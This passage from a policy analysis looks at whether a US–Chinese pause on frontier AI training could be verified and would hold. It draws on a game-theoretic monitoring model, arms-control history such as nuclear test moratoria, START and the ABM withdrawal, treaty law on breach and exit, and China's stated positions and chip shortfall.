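If both countries pause, neither overtakes the other and the pause can last longer. Gan estimates that a 24-month mutual pause, with safety research continuing, would cut the risk of catastrophe to 7%, though without the assumption about the first finisher the risk would still be 79%. But either country may keep advancing in secret during the pause.

Suppose the follower cheats while the leader complies. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are back in the race, which is worth 1.0 to each. If it doesn't, the follower gets 3.2, whereas complying would have given it 2.5. Cheating and complying have the same average payoff for the follower when the chance of timely detection is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Above that, a government that cares only about its average payoff will comply.

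"In time" means within the response window, while the leader can still respond to the follower's secret advance before it gives the follower a decisive lead. At the start of the pause, this window is the twelve months the follower needs to catch up, minus any months the leader needs to restart.

Monitoring also costs money, and each country will pay for it only if it still does better than it would by racing. Gan combines the two requirements in one condition:

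ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

- m is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings it would produce per month if a country were secretly advancing.
- w is the response window in months.
- C is a country's payoff from a mutual pause before it pays for monitoring, here 2.5.
- R is its payoff from a mutual race, here 1.0.
- η (eta) is what each country pays per unit of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27 in the same units as the payoffs.
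- ξ (xi) is the temptation to cheat. It is the logarithm of the gain from a successful secret advance over racing, divided by the gain from a mutual pause over racing. Here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating. With a twelve-month window, it is 0.383 divided by 12, or 0.032 findings a month. The right side is the most monitoring that either country will pay for, which is 1.5 divided by 27, or 0.056 findings a month. The left side is smaller, so an agreement is possible. At the minimum level of monitoring, each country spends about 0.86 of its 1.5 gain. When the two countries differ, the monitoring has to deter the one that is harder to deter, at a cost that the one that gains less will accept.

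At 0.032 findings a month, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme, and a country that cheated would succeed about 68% of the time. The agreement still holds in the model because cheating brings no net gain on average. A cautious government may instead insist that a secret advance succeed no more than 10% of the time. By Gan's formula, that would require 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for in the example. Much of the dispute about whether verification is "good enough" is over whether monitoring must make cheating unlikely to succeed or only remove the average gain from it.

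The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the example, the leader restarts because it gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait. Fear of AI makes governments more willing to sign a pause, but enough of it might also keep the leader from restarting, and a rival that knew this could cheat without fear. Gan reran the calculation with the 80% risk from his full model instead of the example's 40%. The leader would then rather be overtaken than race, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. The threat would become credible only after about six months of safety research had made a race survivable enough.

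### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's model, companies keep installing chips during a pause to serve customers, and compute doubles every six months. He assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that started a secret programme two years into the pause would have four times the research capacity it had when the pause began, and the gap it had to close would be no wider. It would catch up sooner than if it had started when the pause began, and the leader would have less time to find out and respond.

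| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. They begin to prefer racing at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. An outsider comparing their best models would not notice this change, because the gap in capability is still as wide as on the first day.

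The date when cooperation ends is sensitive to the price of monitoring. At half the cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, where the example ends because a secret advance begun later could not succeed before the leader's planned restart at month 36. At double the cost, the countries will pay for at most 0.028 findings a month, less than the 0.032 they need on the first day, so no agreement is possible. The date also depends on how quickly the leader can restart. If it needs two months after a discovery, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

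Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and verifying that they do it, can also make an agreement last longer. Gan estimates that this would cut the remaining risk of a compliant 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, this lowers the risk of a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. A more valuable agreement is less tempting to break and justifies more monitoring, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. All of these dates fall well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese agreement.

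Limiting chips would address the cause more directly. In Gan's equations, the window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so an agreement that froze each country's stock of AI chips would largely stop the shrinking, though secret progress in algorithms could still continue it. But a freeze would be much more expensive than a pause on training, because companies could not add chips to serve their customers.

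Agreements between near equals are harder still. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies only on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement can begin at the original price of monitoring, but one can at half that price. An agreement therefore seems easier to reach while one country is far ahead, although a large lead can also make the follower more tempted to cheat. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from freezing the current positions, and the last date for cooperation falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. Export controls could slow China's progress in catching up but also make it more tempted to cheat.

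### How far to trust the example

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also hypothetical, so the precise dates should not be taken as forecasts. The qualitative result is more robust. He varied the follower's compute, the division of control and the lead that would count as decisive, and the window shrank as compute grew in every case that had one to begin with.

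Gan derives how long the leader would have to answer a secret advance by the follower, but assumes that the follower would always have twelve months to answer one by the leader. If the follower's window also shrinks as compute grows, and twelve months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4. If the United States is the leader, Beijing would have good reason to do this version of the calculation, because it would be worried about hidden American data centres.

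He also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, which it may not be. In his own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader's frozen models, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for a military or cyber operation. If temporary leads turned out to be worth little, followers would have less incentive to cheat.

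Meeting the monitoring condition does not guarantee cooperation, because racing remains a second equilibrium even after both countries have signed and paid. A government that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, since waiting would at best let it discover the cheating in time to join the race late. The formula shows when an agreement can work, but each government also needs some other reason to believe that its rival intends to comply.

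In other settings, repetition often sustains cooperation, because two countries that expect to deal with each other for decades can punish cheating later. Abraham and colleagues found that this helps less with advanced AI because the game may end abruptly when one side succeeds. In their repeated model, cooperation is easier when success in any given round is unlikely and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If both governments thought a decisive breakthrough was a year away, the prospect of later punishment would hardly restrain either of them.

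### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan treats monitoring as an expense and acknowledges leaving out the danger it may pose to the country being monitored. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that danger the main obstacle to arms control. They think the cost of inspectors is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, but that a government fears inspectors looking for forbidden weapons will also learn things such as where its defences are weak or how to attack a base.

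Monitoring under an agreement must therefore be transparent enough that cheating would likely fail, which is close to Gan's lower limit, and secure enough that the inspecting state would not rather use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. If the least transparency that would reassure one side exceeds the most that is safe for the other, no agreement works. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspections could be made as thorough as necessary.

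Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, so it could in principle have let inspectors go anywhere and avoided the American invasion of 2003. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it thoroughly enough to reassure Washington would have revealed how to get past his guards. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as proof that it was still hiding weapons.

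Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build and was hard to conceal, so spies could count them and no country had to admit inspectors. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, and only intrusive inspection would have revealed which it was making. Britain refused such inspection partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases, and other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. But the cases are varied, and their arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

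A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outside observer cannot easily tell whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and are spread throughout both sectors. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell these uses apart might see proprietary algorithms, training data and signs of how the armed forces use AI.

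A leaked algorithm would be especially harmful to a pause because, in Gan's terms, it increases diffusion, which helps the follower catch up and shortens the response window that inspections were meant to protect. Even a modest security loss changes his example considerably. If each country counted the exposure as a loss of 0.5, whatever the intensity of monitoring, only 1.0 of the 1.5 gain would be left to offset the burden of inspections. The smallest workable window would then rise from 6.9 to 10.3 months, and cooperation would end a little before month six instead of at month 18.9. This probably understates the problem, since it leaves out the advantage the other side gains from what it learns.

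Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that puts recognisable technical markers or separate hardware into military AI. That might make limits on military systems easier to check, but it would not slow the training of general-purpose models.

Better instruments could make a pause safer to verify. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The two sides reached agreement in 1987 after American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral inspector, if both sides trust it to keep secrets and report violations, and relying on satellites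 where they reveal enough. An AI equivalent of the sensor would have to show, without revealing code, data or customers' work, that a data centre was not training a model above the agreed limit.

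## How treaties and moratoria have held between rival powers

The 1987 missile treaty was one of several agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union each gave something up while still regarding the other as its main enemy. Some lasted for decades, and one collapsed in under three years. Treaty law explains only part of the difference, since some of the deepest cuts the two countries ever made were not legally binding.

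### How a treaty binds a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules and defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. China and Russia are parties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts most of the rules as customary law.

A treaty binds only states that consent to it. Sometimes a signature is enough, but governments usually sign important treaties first and ratify them later, formally accepting the obligations. An American president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the Senate has approved it. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides, and in Russia both chambers of parliament must pass a law. A government that has signed but not ratified must still avoid defeating the treaty's purpose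 until it makes clear that it will not join. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it.

An AI treaty would bind governments, not companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Each government would have to turn the limit into laws or orders that its companies, ministries and armed forces must obey. The United States would still be in breach if Congress refused to pass such a law, or if a later president revoked the domestic rules, as Trump revoked Biden's reporting order. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. The legal scholar Helfer notes that a treaty can lose its force in a country's domestic law while the country remains bound internationally. A treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, so a US–Chinese limit would leave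 Russia free to train any model it could.

### Leaving a treaty and responding to a breach

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A party relying on that exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

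Article 60 covers what the other parties may do after a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty without a legal basis or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If there are only two parties, the injured one may suspend or end the treaty. If there are more, the rest may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own compliance. A pause on frontier AI would probably qualify, so if China trained a model far above the limit, the United States could restart its own training without waiting for the other parties to agree.

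But the procedure is slow by the standards of AI. A party that invokes a breach must notify the others and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of "special urgency". In Gan's example, the leader had 5.7 months to respond to a secret advance begun two years into a pause, so a three-month wait would use up more than half of that time. The United States would almost certainly claim urgency. Negotiators could avoid a dispute over urgency by writing a faster procedure into the treaty, which the convention allows.

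Article 62 lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the likeliest AI example is a non-party gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties have. That argument might well fail, because anyone negotiating an AI pause today would foresee that possibility. A clause covering it explicitly would be safer.

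These remedies mostly let the injured party stop complying too. That may deter a government that values its rival's restraint, but it cannot make a violator shut down a data centre.

### The Security Council veto

The UN Security Council is the only body that can legally order coercion against a state. It can impose sanctions or authorise force in response to a threat to peace, and its decisions bind every UN member. But a decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. A country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. China, Russia or the United States could therefore veto sanctions against itself for breaking an AI treaty.

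Going to the International Court of Justice does not get around the Security Council veto. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state that wins has to ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States then vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine.

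Permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action against their friends as well as themselves. In May 2022, China and Russia vetoed tighter sanctions on North Korea. All five permanent members had agreed to earlier sanctions on North Korea, so the Council might be useful against a smaller state that broke an AI agreement, but not against the three states that would most concern AI negotiators.

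### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The closest precedent for an AI pause without a treaty is the halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere since 1953, and people around the world were worried about radioactive fallout. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the other two to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one.

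President Eisenhower was angry about the timing but interested in the idea. He went ahead with the American series, added more tests to it, and then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October while the three countries negotiated a permanent ban. All three hurried to test as much as they could before the deadline. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices just after it, and Eisenhower complained publicly in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) but kept to the moratorium.

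*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, attributes this early success to three conditions: American experts disagreed about which side would gain from a pause, leaders on both sides were thinking about the long term, and scientists believed that cheating would be hard to hide. Experts from both sides had met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

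About two months into the pause, in January 1959, data from the last American tests undercut the scientists' confidence by suggesting that the threshold for detection was 20 kilotons instead of five. Washington now wanted more monitoring posts and more visits to suspicious sites. Moscow wanted to agree on a treaty first and on verification later, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. By the early 1960s the United States usually demanded 20 inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would accept about three. Eisenhower also saw inspection as a way to open up Soviet society, which was much of the reason Soviet leaders disliked it. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

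The new data turned out to be misleading. Burr and Montford note that the Geneva experts had underestimated the difficulty of detection by less than Washington came to believe. The science of verifying AI development is also young, and misjudging how easily a country could hide a training run might do similar damage.

By 1960 no state was bound by a promise to refrain from testing for a fixed term. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared that the United States would be free to test from the new year but would announce any decision to resume. The Soviet Union had said it would abstain as long as the Western powers did. The pause lasted another twenty months on that basis. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Eisenhower had approved experiments that each had a nuclear yield of less than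 a pound of TNT, which in McDonnell's view violated at least the spirit of the moratorium.

American intelligence concluded in April 1961 that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because getting caught would have done it too much political damage. Officials still worried that it might start, and relations were getting worse. Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and Khrushchev was threatening Western access to Berlin. After a bad-tempered meeting with him in June 1961, President Kennedy wanted to end the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. The United States followed within two weeks, but its first tests produced little useful data because it had prepared them in a hurry.

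The moratorium ended with a public announcement by a country that was ready to test when its rival was not. Nobody had caught either side cheating. A government could similarly prepare for the end of an AI pause without breaking it, by stockpiling chips, collecting data and working on new algorithms, and then withdraw openly. Much of the discussion of AI pauses concerns a different risk, secret training runs.

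### What the 1963 treaty left out

The negotiators eventually reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests, whose verification they could not agree on. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, which each side could detect with its national technical means (its own satellites, aircraft and other instruments for observing a rival from outside). Neither side had to admit inspectors. The United States had proposed something similar in 1959, but the idea succeeded only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments and Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired.

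The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty stopped the superpowers from spreading fallout, but Burr and Montford argue that it also helped them develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. France and China refused to sign, and both later tested in the atmosphere. A cap on training compute could similarly push companies to improve AI in ways the cap doesn't cover, and countries that didn't sign could ignore it.

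### Stopping without a treaty

A government can also stop by itself and hope that its rival will follow, which is roughly what Lifland wants the United States to do with AI. Mikhail Gorbachev tried this in August 1985, when he paused Soviet nuclear testing. The pause lasted about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

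When Gorbachev offered to pause nuclear testing in 1985, President Reagan thought that the Soviet Union had finished its own tests and wanted to stop the Americans from catching up. His officials also remembered that the Soviets had resumed testing in 1961 after an earlier moratorium. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before making the offer public, which made it look like propaganda. The pause never persuaded the United States to stop testing, but it helped revive negotiations. In 1988 the two countries carried out a joint experiment in verifying tests, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. If Washington paused AI training just after American companies had finished a new generation of models, Beijing might similarly suspect that the aim was to stop China from catching up.

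Unilateral restraint worked much better in 1991. In August a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that, whether or not Moscow reciprocated, the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and both sides went further in January 1992. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, found that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, estimate that the two countries together withdrew at least 25,000 tactical weapons. They later dismantled most of these weapons, and no treaty has made deeper cuts.

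Both countries could do without these weapons. The US Navy already wanted to take nuclear missiles off its surface ships, and American conventional weapons had just performed well in the Gulf War. The Soviet economy was in crisis, and a Soviet official calculated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Frontier AI is nearly the opposite, since both Washington and Beijing regard it as a source of future power. Reciprocal announcements may work for particular military uses that neither government wants, but they are much less promising as a way to stop AI training.

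The speed of the 1991 reductions also had drawbacks. Neither side said how many weapons it had to begin with or let the other verify the cuts, and they soon disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said that they would move some warheads to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean a site far from the missiles or ships that would carry the warheads, while the Russians included any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, even one at a naval base. Russia later reported a 75% reduction, a figure that Sokov and Potter consider nearly meaningless without a starting number. In 2004 Russia's foreign ministry called the promises a non-binding goodwill gesture, but Russia seems to have continued the cuts, and in 2018 it described the promises as still relevant. Gorbachev had proposed turning them into a verifiable treaty, but the United States was not ready to negotiate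 one.

### Why some treaties lasted

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991, after negotiating for most of a decade. It limited each side's long-range missiles, bombers and warheads, and required each to declare how many it had and where they were. Inspectors could visit the declared sites and compare what they found with the declarations. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. When one side scrapped a bomber, it had to leave the pieces in the open long enough for satellites to photograph them.

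The inspection methods also protected secrets. Under New START, the successor treaty of 2010, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and their hosts covered its warheads before opening the nose. The inspectors could count the objects under the covers without learning how the warheads worked. If something looked wrong, a joint commission could discuss it before either government made a public accusation.

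START ran its full fifteen years even though the Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing it. Inspections were not the only reason, since relations had improved and Russia could not afford a large arsenal. New START also had inspections, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 after relations broke down, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relied largely on making membership worthwhile. Its parties stopped trading in the controlled chemicals with non-parties, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 wealthier countries paid into a fund that covered their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A two-thirds vote of the parties can also tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already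 covers, and the new limits bind every party without further ratification. No country has withdrawn, although there has been cheating, including emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 that scientists traced to eastern China.

AI negotiators could borrow this design by restricting trade in advanced chips to treaty members and sharing the benefits of AI with countries that give up training it. A major weakness of the comparison is that manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals at a modest cost, whereas a government that stops training frontier models has no similar substitute.

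### The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles, because each feared that a rival with good defences might risk striking first. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

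President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. He did not need to accuse Russia of a violation, obtain its agreement or convince a court that the events he cited were extraordinary. The treaty ended the following June, and the next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect.

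This was a legal exit by a democracy that had come to want a technology the treaty prohibited. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why an American president would not do the same with AI. The United States has also left the Paris climate agreement twice. Poland and the three Baltic states have left the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which Russia, the neighbour they fear, had never joined. The Stimson Center suggests that American actions that undermined the ban may have partly contributed to their decision. Non-parties can therefore weaken an agreement even while all its parties comply.

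### How an AI agreement might end

Finke compared the exit terms of earlier agreements to work out how an AI agreement should end. He counts the Montreal Protocol and the ozone convention that preceded it as one agreement.

| Agreement | Term | Notice required | Has anyone left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 15 years | 6 months | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
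| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, disputed |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | No |
| Paris Agreement | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 | United States, twice |
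| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 | No |

None of these agreements includes criteria for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a party that wants to leave early. (The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, not the six that Finke gives.) An AI pause needs such criteria because most of its advocates want development to resume once it is safe, but nobody has agreed on how to tell when that is.

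Finke therefore proposes a fixed period of five years, during which a new organisation would write conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover the loss of control of AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. Finke admits that, with a fixed date, developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the final months preparing to race. The rush to test before the 1958 deadline suggests that they would.

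A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke arrived at that figure by imagining that a non-party, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre took 12 months, and the fastest completed expansion of a frontier data centre took about four. If a party gives notice when construction begins, it will be free to resume training by the time the non-party can start. A longer notice period might leave it bound while the non-party caught up. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study he cites.

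The calculation depends on construction times, which could fall, and on the parties noticing the project when it starts. It also applies to a rival outside the agreement, not to a party that wants to leave and race. If China gave notice, the United States could give notice the same day, and both would be free to train four months later. China would still have an advantage if it had spent the previous year preparing.

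Article XV of the draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much stricter. The treaty would last indefinitely, and a state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time, it would have to help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterward. This would remove most of the danger of withdrawal, because a state that left would still not be free to train. But a government that insisted on an exit like the one Bush used in 2001 would be unlikely to sign.

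Finke would leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI treaty if no non-party could develop frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which the parties could not leave early. The naval treaty is a weak precedent, since several parties broke its limits or evaded their intent, and Japan left at the first opportunity. A government that wants to leave a treaty but cannot do so legally may cheat.

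### How far the comparison with AI holds

The basic methods of arms control could work for AI. Governments could declare their large data centres and chip stocks, as they declared missiles under START, and inspectors could check them. A joint commission could handle ambiguous findings. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, particularly recommends crisis channels between the major powers, because a government benefits from being able to explain a malfunction whether or not it trusts its rival. He makes a similar case for requiring a human to authorise lethal force. Limits on training are harder because each side gives up something valuable and benefits only if the other makes the same sacrifice.

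Amir thinks the nuclear comparison fails on enforcement, because data, algorithms, chips and talent are spread across the world economy and no one can inspect a model as they would a reactor. This is partly right, but a large data centre and its chips are much harder to hide than an algorithm.

START covered weapons belonging to armed forces, whereas AI inspectors would enter the premises of private companies with trade secrets and customers who had not agreed to inspection. Governments have already accepted something similar under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose international inspectors routinely visit private chemical plants. But it is easier to tell what those plants are making than what a data centre's chips are doing.

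AI also changes much faster than the weapons in earlier treaties. If negotiators took as long as they did over START, the models they set out to limit would be obsolete before anyone signed. Governments would have to lower a compute threshold regularly as algorithms improved. Under the ordinary rules for multilateral treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, so any government could keep the old threshold. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote is a better model, though the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto.

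Under START, satellites could confirm that a country had cut up a bomber, but no inspection could prove that a company had deleted every copy of an AI model's weights. A government leaving an AI agreement could therefore resume immediately from its best hidden model. It would still need large numbers of chips to train a stronger one, so chips are more practical for an agreement to count than models.

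## China's position, record and dealings with the United States on AI

On 8 December 2026 a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing would agree to a coordinated slowdown of AI. Amodei had just said he would support a global pause if it was verifiable and China took part. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that China had noted the remarks and supported deeper exchanges on AI safety at the United Nations and other multilateral forums, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. She wanted "a global governance framework based on broad consensus", in The News International's translation. She did not say whether China would agree to a slowdown.

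Beijing has neither accepted nor rejected a pause. Anyone judging whether it would join one and keep to it has to rely on its other statements, its interests and its record.

### What Beijing says it wants

Mao's answer repeated positions from September. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Guo did not say that AI should keep its present pace. Amodei had also asked Washington in the essay to keep advanced chips from China, and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented Guo's remark as a reply to that request.

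Guo was more conciliatory the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards against losing control. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules and said that no country or company could find a solution alone. He also mentioned version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before, which updates a classification of AI risks and recommends countermeasures.

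The commerce ministry was blunter, calling Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This official objection to curbs aimed at China would apply to any pause that left the export controls in place.

State media went further than either ministry. An editorial in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The paper also quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who called the proposal groundless and hostile because it sought China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Such commentary shows which arguments the Party is happy to see in print, but it doesn't commit the government. Beijing agreed to talks on AI within two weeks, although the editorial suggested it would refuse them.

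The phrase "broad consensus" is harder to interpret. A framework that needs most of the world's governments to agree could take many years, so a state can support one without accepting any limit soon. But China also clearly has an interest in rules written by many countries, where Washington has less influence. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 member countries include no major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". China does not propose a ceiling on training or offer to admit inspectors in any of its statements above.

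### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by counting the months from when the best American model first reaches a given test score to when a Chinese model matches it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

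The three-month figure is well below the six to twelve months Amodei gave in November. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. Published scores leave out any stronger models that companies keep to themselves, and a developer can raise its scores on familiar tests without becoming equally good at original research. In September, American agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used distillation. If the agencies are right, some of China's progress is diffusion in Gan's sense and would slow during an American pause.

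China is much further behind in chips. American controls restrict its purchases of the best processors, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell it the most advanced chipmaking machines. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has to rely on older manufacturing methods and on scarce high-speed memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so the national shortfall is somewhat smaller.

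Chinese developers partly make up for this by smuggling chips and renting computers abroad. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Legal sales have helped less. In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, Stan (2026) reported in September that chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country. The United States tightened its restrictions again shortly before the two presidents met in November.

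### What a pause would cost China

A pause that began today would leave the United States ahead, and its lead might grow during the pause. If both countries stopped training stronger models but could still buy chips to serve their customers, American companies could keep adding the best processors while export controls limited China's access to them. The United States would then resume training with a larger advantage in compute. A Chinese official could reasonably see such a pause as serving the same purpose as the export controls.

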